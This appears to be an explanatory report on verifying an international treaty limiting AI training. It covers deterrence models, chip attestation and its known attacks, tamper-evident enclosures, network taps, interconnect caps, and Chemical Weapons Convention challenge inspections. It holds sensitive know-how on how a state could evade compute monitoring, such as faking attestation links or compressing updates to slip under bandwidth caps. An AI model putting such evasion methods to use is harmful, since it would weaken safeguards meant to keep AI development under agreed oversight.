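Checking what an AI finds can take longer than finding it. Mythos Preview took about a week to improve the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the improved attack was correct. A treaty body might therefore receive reports of possible flaws faster than it could assess them. An attacker with a private copy of the equipment could often skip this checking and try the attack on that copy.

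### Deterring a state that must stay hidden

Cankaya argues that treaty verification does not need perfect security, which nobody can provide. A treaty party wants to keep the treaty's benefits and avoid punishment, so it has to cheat without anyone noticing. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call this kind of attacker a covert adversary. Unlike an openly hostile attacker, which can fail repeatedly and try again, it loses if a single failure exposes it.

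As Cankaya summarises the model, cheating is deterred when

p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L is the loss if caught and G is the expected gain. Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 to a state's leaders and exposure would cost them 100, in whatever units they use. They are deterred if the chance of detection is above 10%. Now suppose the verifier has a 2% chance of catching the run in any given month. Over n months the chance is

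p = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

For a run of one month, p × L is only 2, so the state cheats. It rises to 11.4 at six months and 21.5 at a year. A fairly weak monthly check therefore deters any run of six months or longer.

The result depends on each month giving the verifier a new chance to detect cheating, and attestation alone may not do this. If a state has rehearsed a way to forge reports, a forgery that passes in January will probably pass in February too, and p stays close to zero however many reports arrive. The verifier gains more from adding evidence that can fail in different ways, such as inspections or human sources. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that would show signs of tampering if inspectors later examined it, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat. Cankaya would also keep records so that they can be re-examined with better software, and a state would have to fool future analysts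 as well as present ones.

### When the prize is a lasting lead

Deterrence in this model depends on the loss being larger than the gain. That is plausible if cheating would bring a state a somewhat better commercial AI model, but much less so if its leaders believe a secret run would give them a lasting military or economic lead. With L at 100 and G at 200, even certain detection would not deter them, because p × L could never exceed 100.

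The calculation changes if the others discover the run in time to stop it, because the state then loses the prize as well as suffering the penalty. If G now means the value of a successful run, cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so the verifier needs p to be greater than G ÷ (G + L). The table compares this case with discovery that comes too late to stop the run, with L fixed at 100.

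| Value of the secret run | Detection needed if the state keeps the gain | Detection needed if discovery stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than 10% | More than 9% |
| 50 | More than 50% | More than 33% |
| 100 | Impossible | More than 50% |
| 200 | Impossible | More than 67% |

Early detection determines whether deterrence is possible at all when a state has much to gain from a forbidden run, though it hardly changes the requirement when the gain is small. Detecting the run after the model exists may be of little use, since the state can copy the weights and no longer needs secrecy.

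Fear of the other side also affects G, the gain from cheating. Gloria Z observes that the incentive to cheat is especially strong when a country believes others are cheating. Its leaders may then see a secret run mainly as a way to avoid falling behind. Good evidence that the rival is complying makes such a run less attractive, so verification can lower G as well as raise p.

### When cheating looks like a malfunction

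An anomaly does not prove that a state cheated. Cankaya gives the example of a hash that fails to match, which could come from an attempt to cheat, a bug in the checking software or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory. A state that expects others to accept an innocent explanation has less to fear from each failed check.

In the numerical case, the verifier had a 21.5% chance of noticing a run that lasted a year. If the other governments treat only one in three of these anomalies as proof of cheating, the chance that the state suffers the loss falls to about 7.2%. The expected loss is then 7.2, which is less than the gain of 10, so the state cheats even though the sensors work as well as before.

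A large data centre produces faults all the time, so Cankaya expects an agreement that treats every fault as a violation to collapse quickly under false accusations. Cankaya suggests testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal. The two sides would also agree on a series of steps in which the prover discloses more and more until both can attribute an anomaly to error or malice. Cankaya has not designed those steps, and asks which lessons from verifying limits on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would carry over to computing.

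## Hardware designed for owners who may cheat

Researchers have proposed three ways to get reliable evidence when a government that may cheat owns the machines. Engineers could build stronger security into the chip, lock the chip and a monitoring device in a box that reveals tampering, or check the data entering and leaving the data centre instead of relying on the chip.

### Stronger security inside the chip

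Baker and colleagues trace part of the problem to how companies design chips. Customers pay for speed, and security features often reduce it. Security experts interviewed by the researchers recommended a hardware security module, a part of the chip that does only security work and is therefore easier to protect. In Nvidia's GPUs, a processor with other duties does this work. Outsiders also have little financial reason to report flaws. Nvidia offered no rewards for them when Baker and colleagues wrote, and companies that do offer rewards rarely pay more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws.

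One remedy is to publish the design of the circuits that store the keys and check the first firmware the chip loads. OpenTitan and Caliptra, which Ansari mentions, are open designs that anyone can search for mistakes. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues want to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the design, but they list this as an open research problem. Such a scan would still miss sabotage that leaves the layout unchanged.

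A server could also contain several roots of trust from different companies. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a design in which a separate programmable chip starts before the main processor, checks the firmware of other components and signs measurements of power use. The processor and the GPUs sign their own reports about the software and the model. Extra signatures help most when two cover the same fact. In the TEE.fail attack, the GPU's signature was genuine, but only the host processor's report tied that GPU to the server, so an attacker could fake the link with one stolen key.

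A chip's identity could also come from its silicon. No two chips are exactly alike, and tiny differences make a signal travel slightly faster in one chip than along the same path in another. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns these differences into a number, from which the chip can derive its key each time it starts. The key then does not have to be stored in fuses, where a laboratory might read it. Inspectors from both states could record each chip's matching public key at the factory to build a list of genuine chips that doesn't depend on the maker's certificates.

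However, a PUF only identifies the chip. A malicious circuit inside a genuine chip could still sign a false measurement with the right key. Ansari notes that using PUFs to identify AI chips needs more research, and Cankaya would use them only alongside other protection.

The chip could also count its own operations. Ansari considers the H100's existing performance counters the weakest option against a cheating owner, because firmware can access them. A more ambitious proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. At about 40,000 transistors each, they would use about 400 million in total, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit would be enough if each circuit must also resist an attacker who disturbs its voltage or measures its power use.

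### A monitor and a chip in one enclosure

A separate monitor avoids some of these compromises, because its designers can put security before speed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes such a system, called flexHEG. A guarantee processor monitors what the AI chip does and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from interference. The design would be open, so each state could check it for hidden functions. The rules could change, but the guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it.

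In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, perhaps because engineers have replaced the card that connects the chip to the network. The verifier then does not have to trust what the AI chip reports about its work. Guarantee processors on different chips would exchange authenticated messages to add up the operations in a training run that spans many chips. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this arrangement would slow the chips down. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept a 1 to 2% increase in cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if political leaders strongly supported it.

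Engineers could build the monitor into new chips or add it to existing ones. A built-in monitor is harder to bypass because its signals need not leave the chip, but it requires the chip maker's help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years and that older chips would stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the makers start work. An added monitor could be ready sooner, but an attacker could more easily separate it from the chip, or divert some chips before it was fitted.

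Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. That now looks very unlikely. In April 2026 Ansari still placed it among ideas without working prototypes.

### Revealing interference or preventing it

An enclosure can be tamper-evident, meaning that opening it leaves a trace, or it can respond to an intruder by erasing its keys and permanently disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify what a state has done, because tampering with many devices would not go unnoticed. But it can't guarantee what a state will do, since a government that decided to leave the treaty could openly break every seal and start training the same day. Only an enclosure that permanently disabled the chip would prevent this.

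The reference case requires states to declare their training runs, so tamper evidence fits it well. A state hiding its cheating has reason to fear even a small trace. Ansari, who also favours this standard, compares it with nuclear inspections, which aim to expose violations rather than make them physically impossible. Cankaya doubts that anyone could prove an enclosure secure against an opponent whose full abilities are unknown. An enclosure that can destroy chips would also create a political problem, because China has already objected to Nvidia's H20 over the suspicion that somebody could shut it down remotely.

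But a trace of tampering is useful only if inspectors find it in time. Suppose a state has tampered with 100 of its 10,000 chips, and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. If tampering always leaves a visible trace, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. If it leaves a trace only half the time, the chance falls to about 78%. The 100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about four months, so an annual inspection might find the tampering only after the model has been trained.

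The enclosure must also cover the memory and its connection to the processor. Battering RAM reports that its attack on this connection leaves no trace on present servers, so sealing only the processor would help little. Tamper evidence remains the more realistic standard for a treaty whose inspectors can visit often. It would be a poor choice for chips that are supposed to refuse forbidden work at undiscovered sites, because no inspector would see the seals.

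### Checking the cables instead of the chips

In Cankaya's alternative to mutually trusted chips, the verifier treats the prover's chips and their attestations as unreliable and monitors the data that crosses the boundary around the chips.

The prover would divide its data centre into groups of perhaps a few hundred chips, each with a monitored link to the outside. When a customer sends a question to one of these groups, the question and the answer both travel over that link. A network tap copies the passing data, divides it into blocks without interpreting it, and computes a hash of each block. The verifier receives only the hashes, which do not reveal the question or the answer. The prover keeps the data and a list of what each block is supposed to contain.

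The prover has to make sure that the verifier's tap sends only hashes. An optical splitter, which divides the light from one fibre between two, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the same hashes from its own records and compares them with the copy. It then retransmits the signal with its own equipment, which removes anything hidden in the light or the timing. Another splitter returns a copy of the retransmitted signal to the tap, so the verifier can check that the prover hasn't changed the hashes.

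In June, the verifier picks some of the March hashes at random. The prover must bring the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system checks the data against the hashes and reruns the declared model to see whether it produces the same answer. Software on each system also looks for treaty violations, such as training in a place declared for inference. A result leaves the room only if the systems agree, and it normally contains only the hashes that passed.

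Because simple, secure computers are too slow to run large models, each system would hand the calculation to ordinary AI chips. It would give them the question but not the prover's declared answer, so a compromised chip could not pass the check by repeating that answer.

If the prover cannot supply data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty. If the three systems disagree, no result is released and an investigation begins. The verifier's system could cause a fault on purpose, using the missing result to signal a yes or no, so Cankaya would have the two sides agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

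The design depends on computations giving exactly the same result when repeated, which they do not always do. Computers round numbers during long calculations, so the order of the additions can change the total. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Cankaya says the prover can solve this by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. During inference, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment.

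Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but some of the equipment still requires trust:

| Part of the system | Who must trust it | What makes this possible |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both sides | They contain no computer logic, and both sides can inspect them |
| Cables, enclosures and access to the building | Both sides | Guards, sensors and random inspections |
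| The tap's hashing circuits | The verifier | The verifier supplies them, and the prover checks what they send |
| Equipment that retransmits the hashes | The prover | The prover supplies it, and the verifier checks what it sends |
| The three systems in the isolated room | Each party trusts its own | No result leaves unless they agree |
| The AI chips in the data centre | Neither side | Rerunning samples checks their output |

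Some of these parts are ordinary products. Stock exchanges already record their network traffic, and Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to do so in Frankfurt. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the centre's initial cost. Taps on the much faster connections inside the centre would be harder to build.

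*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) aims only to block secret data transfers through the tapped wires. A prover could still run forbidden work inside the boundary and send the results out another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters, enclosures and jamming could hold such channels below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to transmit.

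Cankaya considers the isolated room much harder to protect, because the verifier's equipment handles the prover's secrets there. The same channel could leak a 3,000-character page, or about 24,000 bits, in 24 seconds. That page might contain a customer's private message or the central idea of a new training method.

The design also suits inference better than training, which involves far more traffic between chips. For training, the monitored boundary might have to surround the whole cluster. A reply in the discussion of an online version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until researchers can verify training too. Under the reference case's rules, a state's declared training runs would then get less thorough checks than inference work such as customer service.

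### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would need a second data centre, but random samples can be very small. If a share p of the records breaks the rules and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detection, whether the data centre produces a million records or a billion.

Small samples might even make zero-knowledge proofs affordable. Such a proof shows that a computer performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it, so the verifier's equipment would never have to see the prover's data. The proofs take a lot of computing. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya applies that speed to a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day:

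| GPUs that produce proofs | Share of the fleet | Requests checked per day | Share of violations that a clean day rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | About 1,100 | More than 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | About 11,000 | More than 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | About 108,000 | More than 0.0028% |

Cankaya expects the same assurance to take ten times as many GPUs for a model 100 times as large. Most of these systems also reveal the model's structure, and they do not exactly reproduce an AI chip's rounding.

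The percentages can also give a misleading sense of safety, because 0.028% at this scale is still nearly 5 million requests a day. That matters little if the treaty limits total computing, but it could matter a great deal if the treaty bans particular uses, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, where a few dozen requests might be enough.

### Plan A and limits on communication

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario, called Plan A, is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its verification scheme includes network taps and reruns, and would also make training physically difficult. The two governments would remove the fast network that connects racks of AI chips and periodically wipe the chips' memory.

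Interconnect limits work because training a model needs far more communication than running it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. In each training step, every copy of the model would have to send about 1.3 terabytes and receive the same amount. At one step every 10 seconds, that is roughly 260 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs that only answered questions with the same model would need about 1.4 megabytes per second, nearly 200,000 times less.

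The idea was tested on two connected computers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. The tests included DiLoCo, a training method that reduces communication by letting each computer work alone for long periods. With DiLoCo, the computers exchanged results only once every 500 steps.

| Work | Traffic between the two computers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| DiLoCo training | None most of the time, with bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
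| Generating images | Bursts of up to 0.7 megabytes per second |
| Answering in text | About 0.01 megabytes per second |

An alarm set at 1 megabyte per second detected both kinds of training. DiLoCo had cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but under a hard cap at that rate, sending even 100 gigabytes would have taken 28 hours. Loading a model at the start also exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software ran on the prover's own machines. They report that Amodo Design, a hardware company, has separately tested a limit enforced by processors on the network equipment.

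Besides removing the fast network, the states would have to cap the speed of the slower network that carries questions and answers, since it could also carry training data. With a cap of 10 megabytes per second for each rack, sending one update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours.

A cheat would compress the updates and send them less often. Covenant-72B's developers trained a model with 72 billion weights by making each update 146 times smaller and sending one every 30 steps. The same compression would shrink an update for a trillion-weight model from 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, which would take 46 minutes to send under a cap of 10 megabytes per second. If 30 steps take 5 minutes, training would run about ten times slower under that cap and about 90 times slower under a cap of 1 megabyte per second. But the stricter cap is below the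 1.4 megabytes per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate for legitimate work on 72 GPUs. Nobody knows how well such heavy compression works for frontier models, which might need thousands of racks, whereas Covenant-72B's training used 20 copies of the model.

Memory wipes would help by erasing a rack's work before the rack could send out much data. But in a first test, Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to wipe a rack and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. The storage drives caused most of the delay, so a wipe might take less than an hour if the states kept them outside the racks.

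Another objection is that a matching rerun shows only that the declared program ran, so the verifier still has to decide whether that program was training a model. The states could avoid the question by permitting only inference programs and models on an agreed list. That would work for widely used models but would be awkward for companies that change their software every week.

The limits also target an older way of building AI. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that reinforcement learning consists mostly of generating attempts at a task, which looks like inference, with comparatively little conventional training on the results. Other methods adjust only a small fraction of the weights. No one has shown that a communication limit would stop these methods. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so this could be the scheme's most serious weakness.

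### Where attestation stands among six layers

Baker and colleagues propose combining several of these approaches. They describe six layers of verification and argue that each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Signed records of the chip's own work | Serious security problems, which may require new chips |
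| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals, compared with reruns of declared work | Unsolved technical problems and a need for trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
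| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Attestation belongs to the first layer. Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because the other layers have to infer from outside what a chip is doing. This layer requires a secure boot process that nobody can disable without leaving evidence, so that the chip always starts software that keeps complete records. Confidential computing would help but is not strictly necessary.

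The first layer also has the hardest security problem, because the same chip does the AI work and checks it. Improving security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole product. Baker and colleagues think on-chip mechanisms will probably have flaws nobody can repair, unless states make a major effort that could include replacing millions of chips. They suggest a treaty could begin with other methods and add attestation later. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, likewise describes attestation from a data centre controlled by a hostile state as unlikely to be sufficient by itself.

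If three of the layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. A state that had stolen a chip's keys would still have to defeat the network tap, and doing both would involve more people who might talk. The whistleblower and interview layers could start almost immediately, but Baker and colleagues think determined states could probably get around all three technical layers until research advances.

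### How soon the hardware could be ready

Ansari rated 20 kinds of hardware governance by how close they were to use in April 2026. The ratings include these:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, rough monitoring of power use |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software that checks a chip's location, chip registers, attestation with commercial TEEs |
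| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Attestation that resists a state, counting operations on the chip, flexHEG |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several governments |

Attestation appears in two rows because the work it still needs depends on the opponent. Commercial products need only more engineering to serve a cooperative owner, but they need research before they can resist a state with physical access. Ansari is too pessimistic in saying that confidential computing on GPUs cannot yet cover several GPUs at once, since Nvidia's newer products can do this. The physical attacks of the past two years still support the lower rating. The list has no separate entry for network taps.

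Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that count their own operations, and that these chips would take another 4 years to become common enough. If the companies started in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari applies the same timetable to other treaty tools and worries that it may be too slow. A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, so governments can regulate most of the supply through them, but this may change as China expands its production.

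Cankaya wants a system that states could install on existing chips within weeks or months. Several parts of it do not exist yet. For example, engineers have built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic at high speed, but only by reprogramming a commercial switch, which might itself be sabotaged. Nobody has settled how to install the taps securely, or how a tap could raise an alarm that the prover cannot suppress. *Fides*, which describes an open-source prototype tap for Plan A, cites a progress report in which Amodo Design graded 17 engineering tasks and found only four active.

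Lucid Computing plans to spend 18 months having one team build a verification system while another tries to break it. Citing Amodo's progress report, it describes such testing as one of the least developed parts of the field. Researchers have been publishing attacks on commercial TEEs since 2018, but these newer designs have had less scrutiny, so their short list of known flaws is weak evidence that they are secure.

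## Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Attestation, network taps and sealed enclosures can provide evidence only about chips fitted with them. A state that suspects a rival of training a model in an undeclared building needs a way to get inspectors inside. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues bases its procedure for such inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons since 1997 and now has 193 members.

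Ordinary industry uses much of what a violator would need, which makes inspection difficult for chemicals and would do the same for AI. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that inspectors can account for missiles but must rely mostly on risk assessment and spot checks for chemicals. Drug makers use chlorine, for example, but it has also killed people in Syria. The Convention therefore treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose.

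The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks compliance with the convention. Its Director-General leads the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors, and an Executive Council of 41 member states supervises the work. Inspectors routinely visit sites that members have declared, and had made about 6,600 such visits by October 2017 (Greengarden 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A challenge inspection can go to any site, declared or not.

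### From the request to the site

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX. Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control. The host has no right to refuse. The OPCW cannot start such an inspection on its own initiative.

*Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the treaty, requires the requesting state to name the country to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an international airport), and the size and type of the site. The state must also describe the suspected violation, give "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion, and name an observer it would like to send. The host may refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. Nobody from either country can serve on the inspection team.

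The requesting state can give the exact location after it submits the request, which keeps the location from the host for longer. Because the request goes to the Executive Council at once, a suspected state with a seat there would learn that inspectors were coming, but not necessarily where.

The Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41, while other decisions on matters of substance take two thirds, or 28. Neither the requesting state nor the host may vote. Because the threshold counts every member, an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection go ahead. Under the draft AI agreement, by contrast, a consensus rule might let the suspected state block an inspection by itself.

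| Time limit | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| 12 hours after the Council receives it | The Council's power to stop the inspection ends |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the host the location |
| 12 hours after arrival at the point of entry | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
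| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another, and talks at the point of entry end |
| 36 hours after arrival | The inspectors reach the perimeter |
| 72 hours after reaching the perimeter | If the two sides still disagree, the host's perimeter becomes final |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host gives access inside the requested perimeter |
| 84 hours | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |
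| 72 hours after the team returns to its office | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The host receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The Director-General receives the final report |

A host that uses all the time the treaty allows can keep inspectors out for 108 hours after they arrive. With the minimum notice of 12 hours, inspectors would get inside five days after the host learns the location. If the 84-hour inspection period begins only then, the whole process takes up to eight and a half days.

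Most declared sites have a much shorter schedule. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and may spend at most three hours on the briefing and inspection plan, so inspectors can be inside 39 hours after the minimum notice. An undeclared site has no agreed boundary, which probably explains part of the difference. But a state that wanted to cheat would probably use an undeclared site, where it would have the most time to prepare.

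Much of that time goes to negotiating the perimeter. The requested perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. A host that rejects it must propose an alternative that includes the whole requested area. Greengarden imagines Syria offering a "much narrower" perimeter, but the annex doesn't allow that.

A wider perimeter can still help a host that has something to hide, because inspectors have more ground to search and wait farther from the suspect building. If a site is a square 200 metres across and the host moves each side out by 100 metres, the area quadruples. The annex discourages this by asking the host to meet at least two of three conditions: the new area should not be significantly larger, the new perimeter should run at a short and uniform distance from the original, and part of the original perimeter should be visible from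 the new one. The host must also give access within the original perimeter whatever happens to the new one.

While the talks continue, the host could try to remove evidence. It doesn't have to record departing vehicles until 12 hours after the inspectors land, so with the minimum notice there may be no record of the first 24 hours after notification. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they film the exits and may inspect departing vehicles. They can also take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may not search people or departing private cars. Those exemptions would be of limited use to someone moving tonnes of nerve agent, but a person could carry an AI model's weights out in a bag.

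The inspectors report what they found and how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the requesting state did abuse that right, it may have to pay some of the costs. According to Trapp, the Conference, in which all members sit, can respond to a violation by limiting the state's rights in the organisation, recommending collective measures against it, or taking the case to the United Nations.

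### Managed access

A state could request an inspection to spy, so the Convention lets the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under Part X, the host may take measures such as removing sensitive papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers and switching off devices that display data. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

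The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a number or percentage of the buildings to inspect, or of the rooms inside a sensitive building. The host cannot know which ones they will pick. Suppose a building has 20 rooms and the inspectors may enter five. If the violation takes up one room, a random choice has a 25% chance of including it. If it takes up four rooms, the chance of entering at least one of them is about 72%. The treaty sets no minimum number, so the odds depend on what the inspectors can negotiate.

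Another measure limits sample analysis to checking whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. The instrument analyses the whole sample, but the inspectors learn only whether it contains any of these, so the host's commercial formulas stay secret. Similarly, the treaty program would run in a TEE and release only a total.

This method is weak because the lists don't include every chemical that the treaty bans as a weapon. Chlorine is not listed, although using it as a weapon violates the treaty. A host that insisted on limiting the test to listed chemicals could pass with a warehouse full of chlorine cylinders. The inspectors would have to rely on what they could see and on the host's explanation of why it had so many.

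A host that withholds full access has to make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the place or object is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. An inspector can learn a lot from a brief look at a chemical plant, which needs tanks, pipes and ventilation, but would learn much less from a brief look at a computer, especially one that the host had logged off.

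Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, avoid collecting irrelevant information, and discard any they collect by accident. The host can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential material from the draft report, but it may not use any of these protections to conceal a violation. An inspector may still have no way to tell whether a cover over a machine hides a trade secret or a violation, so the report must describe how much access the team received.

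### Why nobody has asked

No state has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (February 2026) stated that members had never used the power. No request had become public by early December 2026. The paper comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran.

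One reason is that members have gentler options. A state can ask another member directly about a suspicion, and that member must answer within 10 days. It can also ask through the Executive Council, which forwards the question within 24 hours, with an answer again due within 10 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can ask for further explanation, have experts examine the evidence, or hold a special session. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the state can request a special session of all members.

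Members disagree about whether a state must try these steps before it requests an inspection. Greengarden reports that China, Iran and Russia have said it must exhaust all consultations first. The European Union disagrees and points to the drafting history. An early version said states "shall" try to clarify their concerns, and the negotiators changed this to "should, whenever possible". The final text also says consultation does not affect the right to an inspection. The EU has the better legal argument, but a state that skipped consultation would still have to defend that choice politically.

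The OPCW also tends to favour the gentler options. At the end of 1999, almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing. According to Trapp, the organisation treated many such failures as shortcomings in implementation and offered help, because it wanted to avoid the hostility an accusation of non-compliance would cause. Help was a sensible response, since most of these states probably lacked the necessary staff or laws and weren't being dishonest. A challenge inspection is a much bigger step because it begins with a public accusation.

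The accused state might retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Greengarden suggests that several countries could make the original request together, so that none of them would be an obvious target, and expects the Council to stop a request made out of spite. That may be too optimistic, because the rule that makes serious requests hard to stop also applies to spiteful ones. Eleven members that were friendly to the accused state or undecided would be enough to let the request go ahead. Managed access would then be the accuser's main protection.

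The request must also explain the suspicion, and the best evidence may come from a spy or an intercepted message. The requesting state must provide "all appropriate information", which leaves it some discretion. But if it withholds too much to protect its source, the Council may consider the request unfounded.

An inspection that finds nothing could leave the accuser worse off. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site makes chemical weapons, and that inspectors would find proof at a guilty site half the time. After a clean inspection, the government should still be about 67% sure:

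(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67

The host, however, would present the result as proof of innocence. The treaty does not limit how many inspections a state can request, so the accuser could try again, but it would probably have less support the second time.

Finally, the host could break the treaty by refusing to let the inspectors in, and the OPCW could not force entry. FDD thinks members have hesitated to authorise investigations in Russia partly because a refusal would publicly show how little the OPCW could do. A refusal would at least be a clear violation, which many intelligence reports cannot establish. How much that helps depends on whether other governments are willing to punish the host.

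### The accusations against Iran

For more than two decades, the United States has accused Iran of violating the Convention but has not requested an inspection. In 2000 it alleged that Iran possessed several thousand tonnes of chemical agents. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist on chemical weapons whom Greengarden cites, suggested that Washington may have wanted to protect its intelligence sources.

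The American assessments also changed. FDD quotes a 2006 intelligence judgement that Iran kept a "small, covert" stockpile, whereas the 2007 report emphasised Iran's ability to make weapons when needed. An inspection request in 2000 might therefore have sent inspectors looking for far more than was there. The errors about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion made such a failure easy to imagine, and FDD itself mentions them as a reason for caution.

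The United States has formally judged Iran to be in violation since 2018. In November of that year, its ambassador, Kenneth Ward, told an OPCW meeting that Iran had not declared a plant for filling aerial bombs (The Algemeiner, *US Ambassador*, 2018). A challenge inspection could examine such a plant, but the United States raised the matter in a speech instead of requesting one.

More recent accusations would be harder to check. Iran has allegedly turned drugs such as fentanyl and the sedative medetomidine into weapons that incapacitate people. Both drugs have medical uses, and neither is on the treaty's lists. A laboratory could make enough for research in an ordinary room, and the host country could keep the drugs out of the results by limiting the analysis to listed chemicals.

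Iran denies the accusations. In a reply to the American delegation, Iran (2025) called itself the greatest victim of chemical weapons in contemporary history, referring to Iraqi attacks under Saddam Hussein. It also defended its seat on the Executive Council for 2026 to 2028. The seat would give Iran early notice of an inspection request, but Iran could not vote on an inspection of its own territory.

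The dispute became more urgent in November 2026. Israel had reportedly warned Washington that Iran was considering using chemical weapons, and American officials disagreed about how serious the threat was, according to *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, an opinion article by Andrea Stricker and Gregory Koblentz in The Jerusalem Post. *‘Same fraudulent script’* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, compared the new American claims to those made about Iraq.

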